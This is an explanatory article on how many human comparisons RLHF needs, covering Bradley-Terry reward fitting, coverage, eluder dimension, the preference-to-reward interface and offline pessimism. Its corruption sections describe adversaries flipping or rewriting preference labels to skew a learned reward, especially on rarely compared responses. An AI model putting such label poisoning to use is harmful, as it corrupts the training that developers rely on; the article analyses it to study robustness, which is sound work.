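# How many comparisons a policy needs when its reward is learned, and when the feedback may be corrupted

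## Comparisons, learned rewards and the quantities in a sample-size bound

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on human judgements when nobody can write a formula for the system's goal. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. A statistical model fitted to many such choices gives each output a numerical score, called the learned reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system until its outputs score highly. Developers use RLHF mainly to fine-tune large language models, and researchers have also applied it to robots and video games.

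The true reward, written r*, is the unknown function that the comparisons are assumed to reflect, and the trained system is evaluated by it. The learned reward always differs somewhat from r*, because the comparisons are finite in number and noisy, and because someone may have falsified a few of them. The theorems in this area bound how much true reward the trained system can lose as a result, and how many comparisons are enough to keep that loss below a chosen level.

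### Policies, episodes and the gap

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. It acts in episodes of H steps. At each step, the policy observes a state, takes an action and earns a reward between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode, so it lies between 0 and H.

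When H = 1, the problem becomes a contextual bandit. Many RLHF methods treat language models this way, with the prompt as the state and the response as the only action, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

The gap, written ε, is the value of the best policy minus the value of the trained policy, both under the true reward. A gap of 0.5 in a ten-step task is 5% of the most that any policy could earn. Some theorems instead measure the gap against a specified comparison policy, as *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) does. This weaker standard is useful because a dataset may contain plenty of evidence about some decent policy and almost none about the best one.

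### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn a reward from choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r*(A) − r*(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. If A has a true reward of 2 and B has 1, the difference is 1, and people pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731. If the difference is 3, the probability is 0.953. When people compare whole episodes, the episodes' total rewards replace the two single rewards.

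The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.731, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them from rewards of 2 and 1. In a contextual bandit, people compare two responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons leave a constant undetermined for every prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, point out that a term depending only on the prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy, even when training includes the usual penalty for departing from a reference policy. Theorists still have to fix the constant. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the parameters of the reward to sum to zero, while Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, measure every episode against one fixed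 reference episode.

Comparisons determine the reward less fully when episodes are longer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons of complete episodes determine the reward except for two kinds of change. One can move reward between steps, as long as every episode's total shifts by the same constant, and one can assign any reward to transitions that never occur. In a fixed environment, neither change affects which policy is best.

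The theory works only if people are sometimes inconsistent. If they always picked the better option, their choices would reveal the order of the rewards but not their sizes. Wang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, where the first always beats the second and the second always beats the third. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. Suppose a policy can choose either the middle outcome, worth 0 in both cases, or a coin toss between the other two. The coin toss is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, so the best action depends on reward sizes that the comparisons cannot determine.

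### Fitting the reward, and the slope constant

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a reward function. It selects the candidate that gives the observed labels the highest probability under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 prefer A. The best-fitting reward difference satisfies σ(difference) = 0.73, so it is ln(73/27) ≈ 0.995, very close to the true value of 1.

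There are too many possible prompts and responses to estimate a reward for each pair separately, so one instead fits a reward function from a chosen class. In the linear class, a response has a list of d features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Maximum likelihood then reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. For a language model, the features come from its last internal layer, and Liu and colleagues list d as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Most of the theory holds these features fixed and fits only the weights. Developers usually train the whole network, so the linear results describe a simplified version of what they do.

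Sampling error in the choices causes error in the learned reward, and this error is larger where the slope of σ is smaller. At a reward difference of 1, the share preferring A in 100 comparisons is typically off by about 4.4 percentage points. The slope of σ there is 0.197, so the reward difference is off by about 0.044/0.197 = 0.23. The slope constant, s, is the smallest slope over all reward differences that can occur. It is 0.197 for differences between −1 and 1, and it falls quickly as the range widens. Bounds on the number of comparisons commonly contain a factor of 1/s or 1/s². Wang and colleagues use the coin-toss example to prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify when the slope has no positive lower limit.

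### How to read a bound

In a typical theorem, once the number n of labelled comparisons exceeds a given threshold, the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A small case shows where such a threshold comes from.

Take one prompt with two responses, and n independent comparisons between them. Wang and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent outcomes strays from its expected value. With their constants, the learned difference lies within ε of the true difference, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

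n ≥ 4 ln(2/δ) / (s²ε²).

The policy picks the response with the higher learned reward. It picks wrongly only if the learned difference has the wrong sign, and an error of at most ε can reverse the sign only if the true difference is at most ε. The gap is therefore at most ε.

With s = 0.197, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 38,200 comparisons. Halving ε quadruples this, to about 152,700. The number is much less sensitive to δ, since cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only doubles it from the original 38,200 to about 78,700.

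δ accounts for chance in sampling the data. If many teams each collected 38,200 new comparisons, on average at least 95% of the teams would get a gap of 0.1 or less. δ does not account for falsified labels or for people whose choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The formula's number is sufficient, but far fewer comparisons are needed here. The hardest case is a true difference just above 0.1, where people pick the better response about 52.5% of the time. A direct calculation shows that roughly 1,100 comparisons are then enough for 95% confidence. The formula gives about 35 times as many because each step of the proof overestimates what is needed. Bounds of this kind are more reliable for showing how n grows with the other quantities than for estimating n itself.

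For a linear reward with d features, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the maximum-likelihood fit is at most an unspecified constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/(s²n)), plus a small correction. The required n therefore grows in proportion to d. At d = 4,096 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term ln(1/δ) hardly matters, since it is about 3. When the class is a finite list of functions, the logarithm of the list's length usually replaces d, so a million candidates contribute about 13.8.

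An algorithm that learns by acting needs episodes as well as comparisons. Wang and colleagues count the two separately, as interactions with the environment and queries to human evaluators. A simulated robot can run a million episodes with nobody watching. An algorithm may need few comparisons and many episodes, or the reverse, so a claim about "sample complexity" means little unless the reader knows which of the two it refers to.

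### From reward error to policy error

Suppose the learned reward is within e of the true reward for every state and action at every step, and training finds the policy that is best under the learned reward. How much less true reward can this policy earn than the policy that is best under the true reward?

Write p for the policy that is truly best and q for the policy that training produced. Let J be a policy's value under the true reward and K its value under the learned reward. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

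J(p) − J(q) = [J(p) − K(p)] + [K(p) − K(q)] + [K(q) − J(q)].

An episode has H steps and the two rewards differ by at most e at each step, so the first and last brackets are each at most He. The middle bracket is at most zero because q is the best policy under the learned reward. The gap is therefore at most 2He.

With ten steps and e = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.4 out of a possible 10. The factor of 2 is necessary because the loss can reach this bound. If every step offers one action with a true reward of 0.52 and another with 0.48, and the learned reward is 0.50 for both, then every error is exactly 0.02. A policy that maximizes the learned reward may still choose the worse action every time, losing 0.04 at each step and 0.4 over the episode. The free constant doesn't affect the loss, since adding it to every reward shifts the value of all policies equally.

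Training rarely finds the exact optimum, but the same argument can account for the remaining error. Wang and colleagues show that if the reward errors stay below ε/(4H) and the algorithm gets within ε/2 of the best value under the learned reward, the true gap is at most ε. For a single step with a linear reward, Zhou and colleagues prove the corresponding result that the policy loses at most twice the error in the weights.

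### Coverage

The weak point in this argument is the condition "for every state and action". Fitting a reward to comparisons controls only the average error over the pairs that people compared, so the error can still be large on anything they rarely or never saw. Training the policy makes this worse because it favors the highest-scoring responses, including those that score highly only by mistake.

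Zhu and colleagues use an example with two actions, response A with features (1, 1) and response B with features (1, 0). Their rewards are w₁ + w₂ and w₁, where the weights w₁ and w₂ vary freely. Comparing A with B determines w₂ but gives no information about w₁, however many people take part. This is enough to choose between A and B. But if we add a third response, C, with features (2, 0), its advantage over B is w₁, which these comparisons cannot determine.

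Coverage is how well the compared options represent what the target policy does. For linear rewards, it is measured by a factor that multiplies the error bound. Suppose 99% of the comparisons are between A and B and 1% are between C and B. Measured relative to B, the factor is √(1/0.99), or about 1, for a policy that answers A, and √(1/0.01) = 10 for a policy that answers C. The error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so judging C as precisely as A takes about a hundred times as many comparisons in total. Pessimistic algorithms, which score a policy by the worst reward function still consistent with the data, need good coverage only of the policy they are compared against.

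The papers define coverage differently, which makes their bounds hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues use a ratio they call the relative condition number. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a "connectivity" that one can compute on real datasets. They fitted linear rewards to 10,000 pairs from each of several public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following set. Rewards fitted to HH-RLHF, which leans towards safety questions, ranked 74.0% of the test pairs correctly. Rewards fitted to SHP, which has almost five times the connectivity, ranked 78.4% correctly. Rewards fitted to UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, at 82.2%, even though those pairs have lower connectivity than SHP. They also have larger differences in reward between the responses, so coverage explains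 only part of the accuracy.

### Noise, a wrong model and deliberate corruption

A learned reward can be wrong for reasons that respond very differently to more data.

Sampling noise shrinks as n grows. In a synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points at 128 comparisons to 2.8 at 131,072. This drop is far smaller than the 32-fold reduction that a square-root law would give for a thousandfold increase in data. They trained a neural network for a fixed number of passes, which may be part of the reason.

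More comparisons do not remove the error that comes from a wrong model. The true reward r* may lie outside the class of functions that the fit searches. Lee and colleagues measure this by the smallest mean squared distance between r* and any function in the class. Their measure includes terms that depend only on the prompt, which are harmless when the data are comparisons, so a large value need not be a problem. People's preferences may also not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair, an error of 20 percentage points at any n. When Pukdee and colleagues altered their synthetic preferences so that no reward function could reproduce them, the error fell from 10.2 points to 6.6 over the same range of n. They also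 prove that the fit in this case approaches the closest Bradley-Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. The choice of which pairs to show people therefore affects the learned reward even with unlimited data.

Deliberate corruption is different because the errors can all be in the same direction. In the earlier example, where A won 73 of 100 comparisons, an adversary who reverses ten of A's wins lowers the learned reward difference from 0.99 to 0.53, and one who reverses 24 makes B look better. Collecting 100,000 comparisons does not help if the adversary still controls a tenth of them, but it nearly eliminates the damage if the adversary is limited to ten reversals in total.

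For this reason it matters a great deal how a theorem limits the corruption. Three models recur.

| Corruption model | What can change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | Every reward that the training algorithm receives | Each reward moves by at most a fixed amount |
| Corrupted fraction (ζ) | Records in a fixed dataset | At most ζn of the n records |
| Flip budget (C) | Labels that arrive during online learning | At most C reversals in total |

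Wang and colleagues assume bounded perturbation of the rewards. They call an algorithm robust if it still finds a policy within ε of the best when every reward is slightly off. The perturbation can be the error of the learned reward, so it doesn't require an adversary.

The corrupted fraction applies to data already collected. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and then rewrites up to a fraction ζ of the records in any way, including the episodes themselves. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker change only the labels. Both versions allow for the most harmful changes possible to the altered records, so they cover careless labelling as well as malice.

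The flip budget applies to learning in rounds, where the algorithm chooses two actions and then receives a label. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) lets the adversary see both the chosen pair and the honest label before deciding whether to reverse the label. In earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues, the adversary had to commit before the algorithm chose. Studies of numerical rewards often limit the total size of the changes instead of their number. For comparisons the two limits are the same, because reversing a label always changes it by exactly 1. A budget of C over n rounds lets the adversary reverse a share C/n of the labels, so an adversary with a constant share has a budget that grows with n.

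When coverage is poor, the learned reward of some responses can have a large error even if only a small fraction of the comparisons is corrupted. In the earlier example, only 1% of the comparisons involved response C. An adversary with ζ = 0.01 can rewrite all of them and so set the learned reward of C to any value within the range that the fit allows.

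## Feeding a learned reward to an algorithm that tolerates small reward errors

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms need a numerical reward after each action, and many come with proofs of how fast they learn. Wang and colleagues show how to reuse these algorithms and their proofs when people supply only comparisons. They place a program called the preference-to-reward interface between the training algorithm and the people. It turns comparisons into numerical rewards and requests new comparisons only when the earlier ones leave a reward too uncertain. These rewards have small errors, so the training algorithm must be able to tolerate them.

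### Robust training algorithms

An algorithm is g(ε)-robust if it finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, even when every reward it receives is off by up to g(ε). The errors may follow any pattern, even the most harmful. C(ε, δ) is the number of episodes the algorithm needs.

Tolerance of small reward errors is common. In a tabular problem, which has finitely many states and actions, every algorithm that trains to a gap of ε/2 has this property with g(ε) = ε/(4H), by the 2He bound of the previous section. For ε = 0.1 and H = 5, the rewards must be accurate to within 0.005. Many algorithms that use linear functions tolerate errors of ε divided by a polynomial in d and H.

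### The interface, step by step

People may compare single actions, each taken in some state, or whole episodes. "Option" covers both here, and the single-action case comes first. At the start, a random policy acts once and supplies a reference option, x₀. The set of plausible rewards initially contains every function in the reward class. Whenever the training algorithm needs the reward of an option x, the interface does the following:

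1. If x has come up before, return the stored answer.
2. Otherwise, compute r(x) − r(x₀) for every plausible function r. If the largest and smallest of these values differ by less than g(ε), return any of them without asking anybody.
3. If they differ by more, have people compare x with x₀ m times. Return the reward difference that best fits the share who preferred x.
4. After such a query, discard the functions that fit the answers badly. A function stays only if its squared differences from all the queried answers add up to at most g(ε)²/16.

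Suppose g(ε) = 0.05. If the plausible functions put the advantage of x over x₀ between 0.30 and 0.33, the interface returns a value such as 0.31 without asking anyone to compare the options. If they put it between 0.1 and 0.6, people compare the two options. If 62% prefer x, the interface returns ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49 and discards the functions whose values are too far from this estimate.

Every answer gives a reward relative to that of x₀, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Wang and colleagues allow only options that a policy has encountered, since people may struggle to judge artificial ones, such as images of random pixels.

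The third step treats m judgements of the same pair as independent. One person asked the same question m times would mostly repeat their first answer, so in practice the judgements must come from many people, and r* then describes the preferences of a group. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an extension in which people rank K options at once. If half the options are copies of x and half are copies of x₀, one ranking could replace about K/2 comparisons, but only if the person ranked each pair of copies independently, which they consider unlikely. The averaging also assumes that nobody has flipped any labels.

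### Eluder dimension

The number of comparisons depends on how often the agreement test in the second step can fail. Wang and colleagues bound the number of failures using the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 to measure the complexity of a class of functions.

Given a tolerance t, an option is new relative to a list of earlier options if the class contains two functions that differ by more than t on the option, even though their squared differences over the list add up to at most t². The eluder dimension at scale t₀ is the length of the longest sequence in which every option is new relative to the ones before it, for some fixed tolerance t of at least t₀.

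If three responses have three unrelated rewards, the eluder dimension is 3, because knowing two of the rewards doesn't help predict the third. Shared features reduce the number of responses whose rewards can't be predicted from the others. With the earlier features of (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (2, 0) for C, exact rewards for A and B determine both weights, and therefore the reward for C. With a tolerance of t, however, C can still be new, because two functions that differ by 0.9t on B differ by 1.8t on C, which exceeds the tolerance. For this reason the eluder dimension of a linear class is not exactly d. Wang and colleagues bound it by a constant times (d + 1) ln(1 + (γ + H)/t₀), plus 1, where γ limits the size of the weights. The bound has d + 1 instead of d because comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined.

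A class of reward functions can have a very large eluder dimension even when the logarithm of its size is small. If at most one of a million responses has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the logarithm of the number of candidate functions is only 13.8. But learning that one response has a reward of 0 rules out only one candidate. The reward of every other response can still be uncertain until somebody has judged it, so the eluder dimension is one million.

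### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem assumes that the reward class contains r*, that the preference function σ is known, and that its slope is at least s for every reward difference between −H and H. Take any g(ε)-robust algorithm that needs C(ε, δ) episodes when it receives numerical rewards. Combined with the interface, it finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using

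- the same C(ε, δ) episodes, and
- a number of comparisons of order d²/(s² g(ε)²), up to logarithms.

Here d is the eluder dimension, at scale g(ε)/2, of the reward class with a free constant added.

The proof starts with a single queried option. As in the Hoeffding calculation of the previous section, m comparisons determine its reward difference to within e if m is of order ln(1/δ)/(s²e²). Wang and colleagues choose e = g(ε)/(8√d), so m includes a factor of d. The estimates for about d options must all be this accurate, so each can fail with probability only about δ/d. This makes m of order d ln(d/δ)/(s² g(ε)²).

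With errors this small, the squared errors over d queried options add up to at most g(ε)²/64, which is below the limit of g(ε)²/16, so the interface never discards r*. When it returns a reward without a query, r* is among the functions whose values agreed, so the returned value is within g(ε) of the true one.

If the agreement test fails on x, two plausible functions differ by at least g(ε) there, so at least one of them differs from r* by at least g(ε)/2 on x. On the options queried earlier, measured by the root of the summed squares, this function is within g(ε)/4 of the recorded answers, which are within g(ε)/8 of r*, so it is within 3g(ε)/8 of r*. So x is new relative to the earlier options at a tolerance of about g(ε)/2, which can happen at most d times. Multiplying d options by m comparisons each gives the d² in the theorem.

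The comparisons may produce an inaccurate reward with probability δ, and the training algorithm may fail with probability δ even when its rewards are accurate enough, so setting δ = 0.025 gives 95% confidence overall. The number of comparisons grows slowly as δ shrinks, because it depends on δ only through ln(d/δ). With d = 50, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number by about 57%.

The proof also shows that training pauses for human judgement at most d times, which is an advantage over asking people about every action the algorithm takes. One could instead fit the whole reward function before training begins, but someone would first have to collect varied enough examples, which Wang and colleagues argue is at least as hard as the original learning problem. With the interface, no one has to collect them beforehand, because the training algorithm does the exploring.

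### A tabular example

For tabular problems, Wang and colleagues combine the interface with UCBVI-BF, an existing algorithm that favors actions whose value is still uncertain. With S states and A actions, d is about SA. The method needs on the order of

- H³SA/ε² episodes, and
- H²S²A²/(s²ε²) comparisons.

Suppose there are 10 states and 5 actions, with H = 5 and ε = 0.1, and people compare single actions, whose rewards differ by at most 1. Without constants and logarithms, the first formula gives 125 × 50/0.01 = 625,000 episodes. The slope constant for reward differences between −1 and 1 is 0.197, so the second formula gives 25 × 2,500/(0.197² × 0.01), or about 160 million comparisons.

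This calculation uses a narrower range than the theorem, which assumes a minimum slope over all differences from −H to H. The narrower range is valid for single actions if the third step of the interface uses only reward differences between −1 and 1. Over the theorem's full range, here −5 to 5, the slope constant is 0.0066, because it shrinks exponentially as the range widens, and the formula gives about 140 billion comparisons.

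Wang and colleagues stress that the number of comparisons does not scale with the number of episodes, so a training algorithm that needs ten times as many episodes at the same tolerance g(ε) needs no more comparisons. The number is still large. The example uses about 260 comparisons per episode, although the reward consists of just 50 unknown numbers, and the constants in the proof make the total much larger. With those constants, d = 50, δ = 0.05 and g(ε) = 0.005, each of the 50 state-action pairs takes about 110 billion comparisons, for a total of 5.5 trillion.

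Much of this comes from the method of proof. In a tabular problem, one can skip the agreement test, compare each of the 50 pairs with x₀ until its reward is accurate to g(ε), and store the result. There is no need to add up errors across pairs, so the extra factor of d in m disappears. The same rough formula, which omits constants and logarithms, then gives 3.2 million comparisons instead of 160 million. The general argument is worth the extra comparisons only when there are too many options to list and the reward of one gives information about the reward of another.

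The independence from the number of episodes also fails for algorithms that are not known to be robust. Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm robust by replacing each reward r with a random reward of 2H or −2H, choosing 2H with probability 1/2 + r/(4H) so that the average is still r. A small error in r then changes the probability of choosing 2H only slightly. If each error is at most 1/C, where C is the number of episodes, any sequence of random rewards is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as it would be with correct rewards. A failure probability of δ therefore grows to at most 3δ.

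The conversion needs no extra episodes beyond those needed to start from δ/3. But it gives only g(ε) = 1/C, so the number of comparisons becomes d²C²/s², which grows with the square of the number of episodes. With C = 625,000, as in the example, that is about 25 quadrillion comparisons. The conversion proves that robustness is always possible, but it requires far too many comparisons to use with human judges.

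### Larger state spaces

Tables are useless when there are too many states to visit. For such problems Wang and colleagues use GOLF, an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible value functions and acts on the most optimistic of them. A value function predicts the total future reward after each action. The Bellman-eluder dimension, written D here, plays a role for these predictions similar to that of the eluder dimension for rewards, and it is small for many standard problem types. GOLF tolerates reward errors of order ε/(H√D). Combined with the interface, it needs

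- D H⁴ ln|F|/ε² episodes, where |F| is the number of candidate value functions, and
- D d²H²/(s²ε²) comparisons.

The number of comparisons has the same form as in the tabular case, with an additional factor of D. If D = 20, the rewards must be about 4.5 times as accurate, which takes 20 times as many comparisons.

The free constant in the reward class may also increase the number of comparisons needed, though it has little effect for linear rewards. For a general class with eluder dimension d₀, the only bound on d that Wang and colleagues prove after adding the constant is of order H d₀^1.5/g(ε). Substituting this for d gives H²d₀³/(s² g(ε)⁴) comparisons, so halving the permitted reward error g(ε) could multiply the number by 16 instead of 4.

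### When no amount of data identifies the best policy

The theorem requires the preference function to be known and to have a minimum slope. Wang and colleagues prove that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited comparisons and complete knowledge of the environment. The coin-toss example in the previous section showed this for the slope condition.

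Their example for an unknown preference function again has three outcomes. People prefer the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic function fits these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A function that rises in a straight line up to a reward difference of 0.3, and less steeply after that, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

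Suppose a policy can choose between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 61% chance of the first outcome and a 39% chance of the third. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the logistic rewards and +0.005 under the others, while the middle outcome is worth 0 under both. (Wang and colleagues print the two percentages the other way round, which would make the middle outcome better in both cases. Swapping them repairs the example.) These differences are tiny compared with the 0.25 in the coin-toss example. The bigger practical problem is that both curves fit the comparisons perfectly, so a developer who assumes the logistic function would see no sign in them that the assumption was wrong.

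### Comparing whole episodes

People often judge a finished result, such as a complete answer or a robot's whole movement. The interface needs no changes, but the training algorithm must then learn from one reward per episode. Wang and colleagues use OMLE, which keeps a set of plausible models of the environment and plans with the most optimistic one. Their adapted version tolerates reward errors of order ε/√d, so it needs on the order of d³/(s²ε²) comparisons. The slope constant must now cover differences between the total rewards of two episodes, which can be as large as H.

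Wang and colleagues attribute the cubic dependence on d to treating the training algorithm as a black box. In an appendix they rewrite OMLE to use the comparisons directly, keeping every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum. This takes H²d ln|R|/(s²ε²) comparisons, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, plus a term for learning the environment. For a linear reward, the quantity that replaces ln|R| grows in proportion to d, so the improvement is from d³ to d², rather than from cubic to linear as they describe it. The rewritten algorithm also needs more comparisons when the environment is harder to learn, which was not true of the interface.

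Learning from feedback on whole episodes can be exponentially harder than learning from feedback on single steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems with two steps, a known environment and a reward that depends on d features through a simple nonlinear function. Existing algorithms need about d²/ε² episodes when they see a numerical reward at each step, but any algorithm that sees only the episode's total reward needs a number of episodes exponential in d to get within 0.1 of the best policy. Comparisons of episodes carry even less information than totals. The eluder dimension of the episode totals must therefore be exponential in d, which makes the interface's bound useless on these problems.

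Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on coverability instead of the eluder dimension of the reward. Coverability is small when a single distribution over states and actions can represent what every policy does. If the value and reward functions have about d parameters, their algorithm needs on the order of d H³/ε² comparisons, multiplied by the coverability and an unspecified factor for the slope. However, people must judge every round of exploration, so the number of comparisons again depends on the environment.

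### Later bounds on the number of comparisons

The factor 1/ε² cannot be removed in general. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari and colleagues (2023) proved that an algorithm whose average loss during learning falls to ε must request on the order of 1/ε² comparisons on some problems. They conjecture that the dependence on the eluder dimension in their upper bound can be improved.

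For whole episodes and a linear reward, later methods differ in how they trade d against s. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first learn a model of the environment, then choose pairs of policies whose features differ in directions that earlier pairs left uncovered. After all the episodes have been collected, people compare them in one batch. The number of comparisons grows as d² and does not depend on the environment, but finding the best pair of policies is computationally intractable.

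Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that search. They draw a random reward function, with more variation in directions where the comparisons leave the reward more uncertain, and train a policy on it with any standard algorithm. People then compare an episode from this policy with one from the previous policy.

| Method | Comparisons, without logarithms and powers of H | Main drawback |
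|---|---|---|
| Interface with OMLE (Wang and colleagues) | d³/(s²ε²) | Cubic in d |
| Rewritten OMLE (Wang and colleagues) | d²/(s²ε²), plus a term for the environment | Harder environments need more comparisons |
| Episodes collected first (Zhan and colleagues) | d²/(s²ε²) | Intractable search over policies |
| Random reward functions (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | d³/(sε²) | Cubic in d |

The last method needs fewer comparisons than the third only if 1/s is larger than d. With d = 50, this condition fails when reward differences are at most 1 (1/s is about 5) and holds when they can be as large as 5 (1/s is about 150).

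For nonlinear rewards, *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) replaces one of the two factors of the eluder dimension with the logarithm of the size of the reward class. Its algorithm requests a comparison only when randomly drawn reward functions disagree about a pair by more than a set threshold. In a class like the one with a million responses, this could reduce the leading factor from a trillion to about 14 million. The guarantee is weaker than Wang and colleagues' because it holds only on average over problems drawn from a known distribution.

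When people compare single actions (H = 1) and the reward is linear, d² is already the best possible rate for the number of comparisons needed to keep the average loss during learning small. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proves that the total loss over T rounds is of order d√T + d³/s in this case. The first term matches a known lower bound. An average loss of ε therefore takes about d²/ε² or d³/(sε) comparisons, whichever is larger.

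The slope constant is absent from d²/ε² because the algorithm increasingly compares good options with each other, where reward differences are near zero and the logistic function is steepest. The interface of Wang and colleagues instead compares every option with a single one produced by a random policy. Good options may beat it almost every time, and such predictable comparisons carry little information.

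Ben Yahmed and colleagues call the d³/s term lower-order, which is correct only for very small ε. At d = 50 and s = 0.197, it exceeds the leading term until ε falls below about 0.004. At ε = 0.1, it accounts for about 6.4 million comparisons, compared with 250,000 for the leading term.

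## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Wang and colleagues' interface can request a new comparison whenever a reward is too uncertain. Many developers instead have to learn a policy only from comparisons that people made earlier, and they can't collect more to fill gaps in coverage. Researchers call this offline learning.

Zhu and colleagues analyzed the basic case, a contextual bandit with a linear reward and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The feature vectors have length at most L and the weight vector at most B, so rewards lie between −LB and LB.

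### What the fit gets right

As the first section reported, the error of the maximum-likelihood fit is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/(s²n)). This error is the root-mean-square, over the pairs in the dataset, of the learned difference in reward minus the true difference. If x is the difference between the two feature vectors of a pair, and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the dataset, then an error e in the weights has size √(eᵀΣe). This norm gives heavy weight to directions in feature space that people compared often and no weight to directions they never compared.

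The proof bounds how far noise in the labels can move the minimum of the average log loss from the true weights. With unlimited data, the loss would have zero slope at the true weights. With n noisy labels, its slope there has size about √((d + ln(1/δ))/n). The second derivative of the loss is the slope of σ, so the loss curves upward at a rate of at least s in the directions that the comparisons cover. If the slope at the true weights is g, the minimum is therefore at most about g/s away, and substituting the size of the slope for g gives the bound.

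The lemma as printed sets s to the slope at LB, but it should be the slope at 2LB, which the proof uses, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB. For L = B = 1, this correction lowers s from 0.197 to 0.105 and multiplies the required n by 3.5.

### A greedy policy that never improves

A greedy policy picks the response with the highest learned reward. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with one prompt and four responses in which this policy keeps failing no matter how large the dataset is. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is always 0 and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero.

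| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward after one unlucky label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of response 1 with response 2 and one comparison of response 2 with response 3. Only the comparison with response 3 carries information about the first weight. Response 3 is better than response 2, but people still prefer response 2 with probability σ(−1) = 0.269.

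When that happens, a larger first weight always makes the observed label more probable. The fit therefore raises that weight until the limit on the length of the weight vector (B = 2) stops it, at about 1.36 for large n. As the last column of the table shows, the greedy policy then picks response 1, which is worth 1.0 less than response 4.

The proof multiplies 0.26 by a further probability of 0.5 and a loss of 1 to get an expected loss of 0.13, which the theorem rounds down to 0.1. That argument covers only n > 500, but a direct calculation gives an expected loss of at least 0.26 for every n > 1.

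Meanwhile, the fit's root-mean-square error keeps falling as n grows. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but it affects one pair in n, so it adds only 2.36/√n to that error, or 0.024 at n = 10,000.

### Scoring a policy by its worst plausible reward

The usual remedy is pessimism, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) also recommends when rewards are numerical.

The pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues works as follows:

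1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the set of all weight vectors within a distance f of the fit, measured in the norm set by the data, where f is the error bound above. This set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that people compared often and wide in the others. It contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any weight vector in the ellipsoid gives it, relative to a fixed reference vector v.
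4. Return the policy with the highest score.

For an ellipsoid, the minimum in step 3 has a formula. If φ is the average feature vector of a policy's responses, the score is the learned reward of φ − v minus a penalty of

f × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ − v)‖.

The small number λ keeps the matrix invertible when the comparisons leave some direction uncovered. If they cover every direction, λ can be zero. The second factor of the penalty is the coverage factor, written Λ when φ belongs to the best policy.

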